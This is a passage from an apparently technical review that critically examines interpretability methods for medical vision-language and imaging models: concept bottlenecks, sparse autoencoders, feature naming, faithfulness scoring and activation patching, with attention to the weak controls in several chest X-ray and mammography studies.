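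But the radiologists rated phrases next to the names of diagnoses, and the reply describes no comparison of the phrases with the films, which was the subject of the reviewer's objection. If CLEAR matches "pneumothorax" to films with a chest drain because reports mention the two together, the phrase would still get the highest rating as a reason to diagnose pneumothorax. The survey shows that CLEAR's explanations are plausible, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's objection.

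Han and colleagues conceded a related point after the reviewer noted that CLEAR's links between images and observations are statistical similarities, with no check that the finding is in the image. They had claimed that every prediction is "traceable to specific radiological observations". They replaced this with the more modest claim that it is "decomposable into weighted contributions", and said in the article that the links are neither causal nor spatial. The reviewer praised the revision and described the remaining limits as inherent in the design.

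### What the design guarantees

A concept bottleneck model computes its diagnosis from its concept scores. If the screen shows every score and weight, the explanation of that step is faithful by construction, which no heatmap or concept vector can offer. But a score may not measure the concept it is named after. A network can compute its "effusion" score from a drain, a mass or small differences in some other value, and the diagnosis will still follow exactly from that score.

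Leakage is the easier of these problems to check for. Without any labels, a hospital can round all the scores to 0 or 1 and count how many diagnoses change. In the lung cancer example, rounding 0.71 up to 1 would expose the leakage. Independent training on rounded concepts largely prevents leakage, but developers have to either accept a less accurate model or label more findings.

Checking that a model's "effusion" concept represents effusion takes the same work as checking a probe or a concept vector. A hospital would have to do this for 17 concepts with XpertXAI, which is a large but possible job, and for 368,294 with CLEAR.

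## Concepts found without labels by sparse autoencoders

Probes, concept vectors and bottlenecks can only detect concepts that someone listed in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that breaks a model's hidden states into thousands of recurring patterns, called features, without using labels or a list of concepts. People or language models then try to work out what each feature stands for. An SAE could reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought to look for, but the name given to each feature is a guess until someone tests it.

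### Splitting a hidden state into features

The 2,560 numbers in one of MedGemma's hidden states don't each represent a single finding. One number might go up for an effusion, a pacemaker and the word "left". The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works because only a few concepts are present at a time. An SAE is trained to find a large set of directions, a few of which add up to any given hidden state.

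1. Take a hidden state h, multiply it by a learned matrix W_enc and add offsets b_enc. This gives one score per feature, and there are usually several times as many features as numbers in h.
2. Keep the K largest scores and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining score by its feature's direction (a column of a second matrix, W_dec), add up the results and add a constant b_dec. The total, ĥ, is an attempt to rebuild h.
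4. Adjust the matrices and offsets to shrink the squared difference between h and ĥ, and repeat for millions of hidden states.

In symbols:

f = TopK(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Suppose h is (1.7, 1.2) and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). If the encoder uses the same directions and no offsets, the scores are 1.7, 1.2 and 2.08. With K = 1, the SAE keeps only the third feature, and ĥ is 2.08 × (0.8, 0.6), or about (1.66, 1.25), so one feature approximates both numbers in h with very little error.

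Before step 2, each score is a weighted sum of h plus an offset, like a linear probe without its sigmoid. The SAE learns its weights by reconstructing h, whereas a probe learns them from labelled films. Some designs let K vary from film to film around a fixed average. Others keep every positive score and add a penalty, λ times the sum of the scores, to the loss. *SCALE* (2026), a study of tissue slides, uses the penalty to turn 1,536 numbers into 12,288 features and treats each one as a "candidate morphological concept". The features are only candidates because the loss does not reward them for matching something a doctor would recognise, and a second training run can produce different ones.

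### What good reconstruction does and doesn't show

Researchers usually report how well an SAE rebuilds hidden states as

R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average hidden state. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

A high R² means the features retain most of the variation in h, but they can still lose the finding a doctor cares about. *PSF-Med* (2026) applied a ready-made SAE to layer 17 of MedGemma 4B. The SAE left only 0.54% of the variation unexplained with about 77 active features per position, which the paper calls "faithful reconstruction". If a small pneumothorax accounted for 0.3% of the variation, the SAE could lose it completely and still achieve the same 0.54%.

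A high R² doesn't show that the features mean anything either. The best evidence for this comes from Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They used 909,873 image slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans, and held back the scans from three of the ten hospitals for testing. They trained SAEs on the lists of numbers that two image models, the medical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, compute for each slice. As a control, they did the same with an untrained copy of BiomedParse that had random weights.

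| Image model | R² of the SAEs | AUC for anatomy, original numbers | AUC kept with 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | 0.907 | 87.8% |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.912 | 82.4% |

The SAEs for the random network reached an R² of up to 0.915, which overlaps with the range for the trained network, but their features predicted anatomy with an AUC of only 0.606 to 0.651. Reconstruction and anatomy prediction also diverged for DINOv3, whose SAEs reconstructed its activations less well but predicted anatomy slightly better. Wesp and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is an insufficient proxy for useful content, and their random-network control should be standard in this kind of work.

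The headline result, that ten features recover 87.8% of performance, is less impressive than it sounds because the percentage is measured from an AUC of zero, while guessing gives 0.5. On that scale, guessing already recovers 55% of the original AUC of 0.907, and the features of the untrained network recover between 67% and 72%. Ten BiomedParse features give an AUC of about 0.80, which covers 73% of the distance from guessing to 0.907. For DINOv3, the figure is 61%. Ten features out of thousands still do surprisingly well.

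The classifiers predicted anatomy, such as which organs are in the slice, and Wesp and colleagues say their dataset leaves out disease. So the study can't show whether ten or even ten thousand features would capture a pneumothorax.

### How a feature gets its name

To name a feature, researchers collect the images that activate it most strongly and look for what those images have in common. A radiologist could do this for a few dozen features but hardly for 16,000, so most studies use a language model or VLM. Researchers then test the name. In a detection test, a model receives the name and some new examples and must predict which examples activate the feature.

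A wrong feature name can easily pass a test. Suppose a feature responds to chest drains. Most of its top images will also show a pneumothorax, so a medical VLM may well name it "pneumothorax". If the test compares films that activate the feature with random films, pneumothorax will be much more common in the first group, so the name will pass. To catch the mistake, the test would need films with a drain but no pneumothorax, and vice versa.

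Several groups have used SAEs on chest X-ray models. *MEDSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) studied MedCLIP, the image-text matching model that Pedersen and colleagues probed for drains. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of a radiology report. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) named the existing neurons (single units of the network) in breast X-ray models without using an SAE.

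| Study | Who judged the names | Result | Check by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wesp and colleagues | MedGemma 27B, on 100 features per model | Picked the right name out of five for 70 (BiomedParse) and 83 (DINOv3) | None |
| Renzulli and colleagues | MedGemma 4B, on 60 images per feature | 21 different names with 70–82% accuracy | None |
| Bouzid and colleagues | GPT-4o, from text only, on 16,299 features | 288 features with an F1 score above 0.75 | None described |
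| Salahuddin and colleagues | No automatic judge | – | One neuron: 3 of its 5 names fitted its top images |

The last column matters most for clinical use, and it is nearly empty. Wesp et al. and Renzulli et al. both say that experts still need to evaluate the names. No study here had two radiologists name the same features independently, so nobody knows how often they would choose the same name. One radiologist's opinion on one neuron can't show this.

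### When one model names and marks the answers

Wesp and colleagues used an easy test. MedGemma described each feature from five of its top images, with information such as the body region and type of scan. A separate run of MedGemma was then given the same five images and had to pick that description from five options. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so scores of 70% and 83% are well above chance.

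The judge saw the same images that the description was based on, so the test checks whether the description fits those images, not whether the feature responds to other images that fit the description. The four wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen other features, so the right one may often have been the only one that named the correct body part. In a trial search for abdominal CTs of elderly patients, the BiomedParse features with matching names returned chest images.

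Wesp and colleagues also selected the 100 features as the best of thousands, ranked by how consistently the same organs appeared in each feature's top ten images. They don't describe any limit on how many of those images could come from one patient. The average scan in their dataset has nearly 500 slices, and neighbouring slices contain almost the same organs, so a feature that responded to only one scan might have scored very well.

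Renzulli and colleagues set a harder test, with 30 films that activated each feature and 30 that didn't, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on average. Their SAE turned MedCLIP's 512 numbers into 8,192 features and explained 98% of the variation in the original numbers. About 30% of the features were "dead", meaning they never became active. They found 21 different names with an accuracy of at least 70%, compared with two for MedCLIP's original numbers, and take this as evidence that the SAE's features are easier to interpret.

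About 5,700 live SAE features yielded 21 names (0.37%), and MedCLIP's own 512 numbers yielded two (0.39%). The list of SAE names excludes duplicates, so the SAE's real share may be higher. But these counts alone don't show that a typical SAE feature is easier to name than one of MedCLIP's numbers. The SAE features' correlations with the CheXpert labels were only slightly more concentrated on single labels than those of MedCLIP's numbers.

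Some names may also have passed the 70% mark by luck. The chance of getting at least 42 of 60 films right by tossing a coin is about 0.13%, so if Renzulli and colleagues tested all the live features, around eight would have passed by chance. The four names with an accuracy of 75% or more are much safer, since chance would produce fewer than one of those. The team also shuffled the names among the features and found that accuracy dropped overall, but they don't report how many shuffled names reached 70%, which readers need to know to judge how many names passed by luck.

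One of the 21 names, "Severe right-sided pneumothorax with significant subcutaneous emphysema and multiple lines/tubes in place", has an accuracy of 73%. (Subcutaneous emphysema is air under the skin.) The feature could respond to pneumothorax, to tubes or to signs of severe illness, and the test can't distinguish between these because the name includes all three. MedGemma's judgements are also questionable here, since it detected only 38% of the pneumothoraces when Kale and Bajwa asked it about them directly. If it detects tubes more reliably than pneumothoraces, a feature that responds to tubes will score higher than one that responds to pneumothorax.

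### Names that come from the words in a report

MAIRA-2 is the closest of these models to something a hospital might use. It takes up to three chest X-rays, the reason for the examination and the previous report. Bouzid and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on hidden states from the middle of its language model, using 158,555 MIMIC-CXR cases. They kept only the last of each X-ray's 1,369 image positions and also removed standard wording. In their published example, these two steps left 176 of 4,348 positions, only three of them from images.

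GPT-4o then named nearly all the features from text alone, because the team didn't trust it to interpret X-rays. A feature named "Aortic tortuosity or calcification identified in chest imaging" is therefore known only to become active around text about the aorta. It may respond to a winding aorta on the X-ray, or to the word "tortuous" in a previous report or earlier in the new one. The name doesn't show a clinician whether the model picked up the finding from the image.

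The names that scored best mostly concerned tubes and devices, abnormal findings, and reporting style. A feature for the placement or removal of chest tubes had an F1 score of 0.96, and one for the use of "however" had 0.93. GPT-4o described another as "Detecting changes post chest tube removal, particularly pneumothorax assessment", which would combine the tube and the disease in one feature. Attempts to steer reports with 67 features sometimes had the intended effect, such as adding an effusion or removing comparisons with earlier films, but more often changed something else.

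Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. Bouzid and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for guessing, but a judge that labels every example in a balanced test positive would get an F1 score of 0.67, because it finds all the positives and is right half the time. A score of 0.75 is only 0.08 higher. The team also found that the judge tended to label too many examples positive because many feature names were too general. Seventeen features shared the name "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings" and scored 0.50.

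These figures are poor partly because the team scored almost all of the SAE's features, whereas most SAE papers report only a selection. Some features may also be meaningful but hard to describe from text. The team reports that it accidentally reversed the order of the feature groups during training, which seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable. The 1.8% therefore applies to one SAE and one naming method, and a better setup might do better. Still, the features of this SAE can't be treated as a readable list of MAIRA-2's concepts.

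### What a radiologist noticed about calcifications

Salahuddin and colleagues instead started with a list of 763 concepts that two radiologists helped them compile. Of these, 369 relate to mammography and 394 are everyday concepts included for comparison. Mammo-CLIP, a model that matches breast X-rays with reports, scored how well each concept fitted each image. Software then named each neuron after the concept that best fitted the images that activated it most. This method guarantees a sensible vocabulary, but it also gives a name from the list to neurons that respond to something not on it.

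One neuron's five best names all contained "calcification", and its top five images all showed calcifications (small deposits of calcium). A radiologist confirmed "benign calcification", "cluster calcification" and "benign skin calcification". The fourth name, "secretory calcification", didn't match anything in the images. The fifth, "stable calcification", could not have been right, because a radiologist needs at least two images taken at different times to call anything stable.

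A neuron for breast implants had a similar problem. Four of its five top images contained implants, but one of its names was "peri-implant fluid", which doesn't show up on a mammogram. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that a single keyword such as "implant" determines the match, regardless of the rest of the phrase. In breast screening the rest of the phrase often matters, since the type of calcification helps decide whether a woman needs a biopsy. An automatic judge that also relied on keywords would have approved all five calcification names.

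More broadly, the study finds that a network trained on mammograms learns more mammography concepts than one trained on everyday photographs. This is probably true, but the main comparison is weak evidence for it. The study named each network's neurons using an image-text matching model built on that network. For the network trained on everyday photographs, this model combined an image encoder and a text encoder that had not been trained to work together. Names like "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet" may therefore reflect this mismatch more than what the neurons detect.

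### A simpler way to score an explanation

Even a correctly named feature may not have contributed to the model's answer. Researchers often test this with a surrogate, a rule that predicts the model's output from the concepts in the explanation. If the surrogate's output matches the model's, they call the explanation faithful. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that many explanations have passed this test only because the surrogates were too complex.

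One common surrogate rebuilds the hidden state from the concepts and passes it to the model's own final layer. Another trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the hidden state. A person reading a list of concepts can't do either calculation in their head. Both surrogates also ignore the importance scores that the explanation displays next to the concepts, so the result would be the same even if those scores were meaningless.

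Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, called SURF, multiplies how strongly each concept is present by its displayed importance and adds up the results:

ŷ = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + α_K f_K

Here f_k is the strength of concept k, α_k is its importance for this output, and ŷ is compared with the model's real output y (setting aside a constant). Suppose a screen shows two features to explain a pneumothorax score, "air at the lung's edge" (strength 2) and "chest drain" (strength 1), each with an importance of 0.4. The weighted sum gives log-odds of 1.2, or a probability of 77%. If the model's own log-odds were 3.0, or 95%, a large part of its output came from something not shown on the screen.

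SURF measures the average error in these raw outputs and also the share of probability that the explanation puts on the wrong answers:

error = ½ · Σ |p_i − p̂_i|

where p_i is the model's probability for answer i and p̂_i is the explanation's. The result is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch.

Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They started with a perfect explanation, which used the weights of the model's own final layer, then replaced its importances with random numbers, and finally replaced its concepts as well. SURF's error rose as it should, from 0 to 0.862 and then to 0.883. The surrogate that rebuilds the hidden state gave a perfect score even when the importances were random. One version of the trained surrogate matched the model's top answer for 98% of images with completely random explanations, but for only 9%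 with the perfect one. Similarly, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random directions work almost as well as real concepts in a post-hoc bottleneck.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods for discovering concepts, with five concepts per answer. On photographs of everyday objects, the SAE did best and agreed with the model's top answer 99.2% of the time, but its probability error was still 0.195. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, an error of that size could mean that the model predicts 80% while the concepts add up to about 60%. On faces, the SAE's age estimates differed from the model's by an average of 3.67 years. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, though the evidence is stronger against the older surrogates than against SAEs. The conclusion also depends on how much error a user can accept, for which they set no threshold, and they didn't test any medical images.

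Among the medical studies, the criticism applies most directly to the use of "faithful" to mean good reconstruction in *PSF-Med* and in the paper by Wesp and colleagues. Kumar and Ahuja point out that there is no clear way to convert a reconstruction error into an error in the model's prediction. The 87.8% figure comes from new classifiers, as with a post-hoc bottleneck, so it isn't evidence about how BiomedParse computes its own outputs.

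Part of the criticism does not apply to CLEAR, because it computes its diagnosis from its observations. But a list of its ten most important observations is also an explanation, and SURF raises the question of how much of the diagnosis those ten account for. If they account for only a tenth, a radiologist who checks them has checked little of the basis for the diagnosis.

Renzulli and colleagues could run a similar test on MedCLIP with almost no extra work. MedCLIP scores an image against a phrase by multiplying two lists of numbers and adding up the results, so each SAE feature contributes separately to the score (apart from some rescaling). They could add up the contributions of the named features and compare the total with the real score for "pneumothorax". This wouldn't work for MAIRA-2, because SURF covers only a model's final layer and the features that Bouzid and colleagues named are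 halfway through the language model, with many layers between them and the report.

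## Experiments that change an internal state and watch the answer

To find out which of MAIRA-2's features affect its reports, a researcher has to change a hidden state partway through a run, let the remaining layers process the altered state, and compare the resulting report with the original. Experiments like this directly test whether a model uses the information it encodes, but their results are easy to misread, whether or not the answer changes.

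### Removing, adding and swapping

A probe or concept vector gives the researcher a direction v, of length one, for a finding such as pneumothorax. To remove that direction from a hidden state h, she computes

h' = h − (h·v)v

The product h·v is how far h extends along v, and subtracting that much of v from h gives h', which has no component along v. If h is (2, 1, 2) and v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), then h·v is 2 and h' is (0.8, −0.6, 2). To add the concept instead, or "steer" the model towards it, she computes h + αv, where α sets how much of v is added.

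Activation patching changes a hidden state without needing a direction. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, say a film with a pneumothorax and a film without one, and saves the hidden states from one run, the donor. During the other run, she replaces a hidden state with the donor's state from the same layer and position. If the answer moves towards the donor's answer, the replaced state probably carried information that affects the answer.

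Suppose a VLM answers a question about pneumothorax on 200 films that show one. Its average log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are 0.5, a probability of 62%. A team removes the pneumothorax direction at layer 20, and the average falls to −1.5, or 18%, an effect of −2.0 in log-odds.

Any edit might disturb the model, so the team needs a control to interpret the change of −2.0 in the log-odds. They subtract 1,000 random vectors from h, one at a time, each as long as the piece they removed along v. Removing random directions from h would be too weak a control, because h has 2,560 numbers and nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to it, so removing one changes very little. If 95% of the subtractions change the log-odds by less than 0.4, the effect of −2.0 is specific to the direction the team chose. If a fifth of them lower the log-odds by 2.0 or more, the experiment mainly shows that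 edits of this size easily disturb layer 20.

Even a specific effect could come from chest drains, if drains were common in the films used to fit v.

### Harrison.ai tests its own model

Mall and colleagues, who work for Harrison.ai, ran experiments of this kind on the company's own model, Harrison.Rad 1.5. They rightly point out that a probe can find a concept in a model that doesn't use it. They call the methods exploratory, and no regulator has cleared the model for clinical use.

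They chose 17 findings on chest X-rays and 24 on X-rays of bones and joints. For each, they averaged the hidden states of positive cases at the last position of the prompt, subtracted the average for negative cases, and scaled the difference to length one. The resulting directions separated held-out positives from negatives with a mean AUC of 0.873 for the chest and 0.895 for bones and joints. Among chest findings, scoliosis (a curved spine) had the highest AUC at 0.999, pneumothorax had 0.797, and pleural effusion had the lowest at 0.776.

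These figures need the same checks as any other probe result. The team assigned each finding to the layer where its direction worked best, which inflates the AUC if they chose the layer using the same held-out cases. They describe no separate test on films without chest drains. Their text also slightly overstates the results for edema, pneumonia and an enlarged heart, putting them in the high 0.8s to low 0.9s when the table lists 0.853, 0.843 and 0.832.

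Mall and colleagues then compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. Breathing tubes and central venous catheters scored 0.75, while fractures and spondylosis (wear of the spine) scored −0.76. They conclude that the model groups findings as a radiologist would. But the mix of patients could also produce this pattern. People in intensive care often have both a tube and a catheter, and people with fractures may on average be younger than people with worn spines. Some of these directions may therefore partly represent age or severity of illness.

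To test whether the model uses the directions, the team took cases without a given finding and added or subtracted that finding's direction at every position. They then measured the change in the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) for the first token of the finding's name. If the model uses the direction as expected, adding it should raise the logit and subtracting it should lower it.

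| Finding | AUC | Change after subtracting | Change after adding | Change after adding twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 0.956 | −2.18 | +5.86 | +7.61 |
| Pulmonary edema | 0.853 | −2.72 | +3.12 | +3.49 |
| Fracture | 0.800 | −8.86 | +1.54 | +1.52 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.797 | −3.65 | −0.60 | −2.64 |
| Atelectasis | 0.785 | −4.44 | −7.44 | −7.63 |
| Loose fragment in a joint | 0.999 | −3.89 | −3.75 | −3.70 |
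| Ankylosis (a fused joint) | 0.915 | −9.91 | −9.74 | −10.21 |

Subtracting the direction lowered the score for all 41 findings. Adding it raised the score at both strengths for 19 findings, eight on chest films and 11 on bones and joints. Mall and colleagues call these 19 directions "bidirectional". They call the other 22 "subtractive" and consider them dependable for detecting and suppressing the finding.

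That description doesn't fit the results. For 21 of the 22, the score fell whether the team subtracted the direction or added it. Adding the atelectasis direction lowered the score for the word more than subtracting it did, and for ankylosis the two edits had almost the same effect. Both edits may simply have disrupted the model, making it less likely to name the finding.

The added vectors were large enough to disrupt the model. At the lower strength, the vector was as long as the average hidden state. Doubling it made almost no difference for most bone and joint findings, which suggests that the smaller vector had already overridden most of what the hidden states contained. Adding random vectors of the same length would have shown how much of the drop was due to disruption, but the team reports no such control.

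The 19 bidirectional findings are better evidence. If their directions were no more relevant than random ones, about as many findings should have shown the reverse pattern, with the score rising after subtraction and falling after addition. None did, so these directions are probably related to the words. They may not be specific to each finding, though. The team doesn't report whether adding "pulmonary edema" also raised the scores for "pneumonia" or "cardiomegaly", as it might if the direction represented severe illness in general.

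A high AUC did not predict which directions would work. The bidirectional findings had a higher average AUC than the rest on chest films (0.93 versus 0.82), but a lower one on bones and joints (0.87 versus 0.92).

The experiment also left out films that show the finding in question, which are the ones a doctor would worry about most. Every case was negative, so "suppression" means that the model became even less likely to name something that wasn't there. The team didn't test whether removing the pneumothorax direction would make the model miss a pneumothorax that was present.

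Mall and colleagues offer heatmaps as further evidence. On a set of chest X-rays, the heatmaps highlighted the right area in 90.2% of cases, although the model answered only 61.2% of them correctly. They infer that the model locates the right area but then misinterprets it. They could have tested this by covering the highlighted regions and checking whether the answers changed.

### One feature and the wording of a question

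*PSF-Med* started from a fault that is visible without looking inside the model. MedGemma 4B may answer "Yes" to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" but "No" to "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?" about the same film. The team collected 158 such reversals on MIMIC-CXR films and used the SAE at layer 17 to look for features that changed with the wording, among which Feature 3818 stood out.

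They tested it with a narrow kind of patch. If f is the strength of the feature and d is its direction in the SAE, they changed the hidden state for the reworded question to

h' = h_reworded − (f_reworded − f_original)·d

This removes only the feature's change between the two wordings and leaves everything else in place.

The same researchers describe one case in detail in a follow-up, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. For "Is there pleural effusion?", MedGemma's log-odds of "Yes" were 8.75 and the feature was at 0. For "Is pleural fluid present?", the log-odds were −0.625, a narrow "No", and the feature was at 268. The patch raised the log-odds to 2.0, so the answer went back to "Yes". It recovered

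(2.0 + 0.625) / (8.75 + 0.625) = 28%

of the difference between the two wordings.

Across all 158 cases, *PSF-Med* reports a mean recovery of 44.8%, with a 95% interval of 40.1% to 49.5%. The average change in log-odds was 1.31, enough to raise a 35% probability of "Yes" to 67%. The patch restored the original answer in only 23 cases (15%).

The controls for these patches are weak. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared Feature 3818 with ten random features that had hardly changed between the two wordings. Since the patch subtracts a feature's change, it subtracted almost nothing for those ten, so it is odd that they recovered as much as 8%. *PSF-Med* repeated the patch on 158 pairs of questions where the answer had stayed the same, and the log-odds changed by only 0.03. But Feature 3818 rarely changes in such pairs (the follow-up found a change of more than 10 units in just three of 30), so there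 was probably little to subtract there either. Neither paper reports trying random vectors of the same length as the one the patch subtracted.

Another experiment in *PSF-Med* has a better control. The team set Feature 3818 to zero for every question, and the share of questions with at least one reversal fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. When they did the same to a different feature of similar average strength, the share of reversals only fell to 15.4%. A general disturbance is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, although the team tested only one control feature and picked it because it didn't predict reversals. Doing the same to any one of four other features that changed a lot with the wording also cut reversals by at least 18%, so Feature 3818 isn't the only one involved.

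A hospital could get much of the benefit without access to the model's internals. The team rewrote every question they could in the form "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", which reduced the share of reversals to 12.4% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

The two papers disagree about what Feature 3818 represents. *PSF-Med* reports that it responds to formal clinical language and is nearly inactive (0 to 50) for questions that begin "Does this show". Sadanandan and Behzadan measured an activation of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" They think the feature distinguishes questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out, but their own example doesn't fit, because "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?" both ask about presence. There is decent evidence that the feature affects answers, but what it represents is still unclear.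 Both accounts relate it to the wording of the question, so neither paper shows that MedGemma uses an internal representation of effusion or pneumothorax.

Finding the feature also didn't show them where best to repair the model. In the follow-up, they trained a small set of added weights in layers 15 to 19, around the feature, and reversals fell from 23 to 7 out of 158 questions. But when they compared layers on another set of questions, training layers 0 to 10 reduced the average difference in log-odds between wordings by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19.

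### Two patching studies with opposite results

Kale and Bajwa suspected that some VLMs encode a pneumothorax but still answer "No". Two studies of general-purpose VLMs used patching to examine the same kind of failure on everyday pictures, and their results seem to contradict each other.

In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) asked three vision-language models yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and studied their wrong answers. Using a method called the logit lens, Zhang applied each model's final output step to hidden states from its middle layers, as if the model had stopped there. For 68.5% to 91.0% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the right answer was the top token in at least one of those layers.

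Zhang then replaced one hidden state at a time in these runs with the state from a different picture. At any one layer and position, this corrected 0 of 50 answers in LLaVA-1.5, 0 of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the answer encoded in the middle layers does not drive the final answer.

The choice of donors makes this result very hard to interpret. To avoid merely transferring the donor's answer, Zhang used only donors whose correct answer was the opposite. Suppose a picture shows a chair and the model wrongly answers "No". The donor must then be a picture without a chair, for which the model correctly answers "No". Copying a state from one "No" run into another should leave the answer at "No", even if that state completely controls the answer. Zhang counted only a change to "Yes" as an effect, so the experiment could hardly have detected one.

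The middle layers may also not have encoded the answer at all. They favoured "Yes" in 95% to 100% of cases where the model's final answer was wrongly "No", but favoured "No" in fewer than 5% of cases where it was wrongly "Yes". Middle layers that lean towards "Yes" whatever the image shows would produce the same pattern.

Zhang found one exception when patching individual attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Patching one head in InternVL3 corrected 13 of 50 answers, and 16 of 50 in a second sample. In that second sample, patching in random vectors of the same size corrected 7, and patching in zeros corrected 5. Patching a neighbouring head corrected none, so the location matters. But the difference from random vectors could be due to chance (p = 0.056), and the patched-in values came from runs that ended in the wrong answer for the picture under test. Disruption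 may therefore explain much of the effect.

In a contrasting study, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues used pictures of objects in altered colours, such as a blue banana, which a VLM may call yellow because bananas usually are. For each of nine models, they ran 100 such pictures, replaced the hidden states at one layer with those from a picture of the object in its usual colour, and counted how often the answer changed from the colour in the picture to the usual one.

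| Positions replaced | Answers that changed to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| Last position only | 0–1% |
| All text positions | 0–2% |
| All image positions | 51–84% |
| Every position | 60–84% |

Patching only the last position, as is common with text-only language models, left 90% to 98% of outputs unchanged. Patching every position had a large effect, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take as proof that their chosen layer controls the answer.

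Replacing all of a model's hidden states at one layer is weak evidence about what that layer does, because the later layers compute the start of the answer entirely from the states they receive. If researchers replace all of a blue banana's states with those from a yellow-banana run, the rest of the computation is the same as in the yellow-banana run, and the model gives the answer it would give for a yellow banana. They would get this result at any layer.

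The separate results for image and text positions are more informative because they show that, at the chosen layer, the colour information that decided the answer was still mostly at the image positions. Patching the last position had little effect because the information had not yet reached it. The same patch after the final layer would always produce the donor's first answer token, since the model computes that token from this state alone.

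This suggests another reason for Zhang's null result. Zhang replaced one position at a time, and only one of the positions tested belonged to the image. In MedGemma, a single image position directly covers 1/256 of the film, so patching it would leave most of a lung edge unchanged. The hospital team in the earlier invented case similarly edited only the last position at layer 20, so they couldn't rule out that the model used information about the pneumothorax elsewhere.

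Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also used steering to try to correct wrong colour answers, and accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points at the best layers. As with MedGemma, steering worked best at an earlier layer than the diagnostic analysis suggested. In InternVL2, steering at layer 3 raised accuracy by at least 3.4 points, while steering at layer 26, where the colour in the picture overtakes the usual colour, raised it by at most 0.3.

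### Backup copies and impossible states

A patch in the right place can still have no effect if the model stores the same information in two places. Suppose the later layers produce "Yes" when either of two hidden states indicates a pneumothorax. Removing the information from either state alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. She would find the effect only by removing the information from both. A model can also restore what a researcher deletes. If she removes a direction from the last position at layer 20, layer 21 may copy the same information back from the image positions.

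A change in the answer can also mislead, because steering can put a model into a state that no real film would produce, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Researchers can guard against this by measuring how far real films with and without the finding differ along the direction, and keeping the push within that range. If the usual difference is 5 units, a push of 100 units doesn't test the model's normal behaviour.

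A subtler problem, called a subspace illusion, can occur even with a modest patch. Suppose a model encodes pneumothorax in a hidden state but doesn't use it. The hidden state has two numbers. The first is 2 when a film shows a pneumothorax and 0 when it doesn't, but it has no effect on the later layers. The second is 0 for every real film, but raising it would change the answer to "Yes".

A researcher now patches along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), which separates the two kinds of film well. She takes a film without a pneumothorax, whose state is (0, 0), and gives it the same amount of v as a film with one, whose state is (2, 0). The result is (1, 1). The patch has raised the second number, activating a part of the model that no film activates, and the model outputs "Yes". She wrongly concludes that the model uses the pneumothorax direction to answer.

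She could catch this by also replacing the whole hidden state with (2, 0). The second number would stay at 0 and the answer wouldn't change. If patching one direction has a bigger effect than patching the entire state, the direction is suspect.

### Changing the film and leaving the model alone

An auditor can change only the image instead of editing hidden states. The model then computes every hidden state itself, and the test also works on commercial models whose internals are private. *PSF-Med* did this with 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present on a MIMIC-CXR film. One test replaced each film with a blank image, and another replaced it with a random film from a different patient. CheXagent, the third model in the table, is another VLM for chest X-rays.

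| Model | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer with another patient's film | Reversals after rewording, original film |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 66.4% | 30.8% | 18.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 85.0% | 19.6% | 9.4% |
| CheXagent | 71.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

MedGemma 27B gave the most consistent answers when the wording changed, but it also depended least on the image. *PSF-Med* therefore warns against treating consistency as a sign that a model is using the image. In an extreme case, Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma 4B only to give matching answers to reworded questions, and it learned to answer "Yes" to everything.

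High accuracy isn't a reliable sign either, as Lotfinia and colleagues warned. *PSF-Med* cites MIRAGE, another 2026 study, in which a model that received only text ranked first on the medical benchmark ReXVQA.

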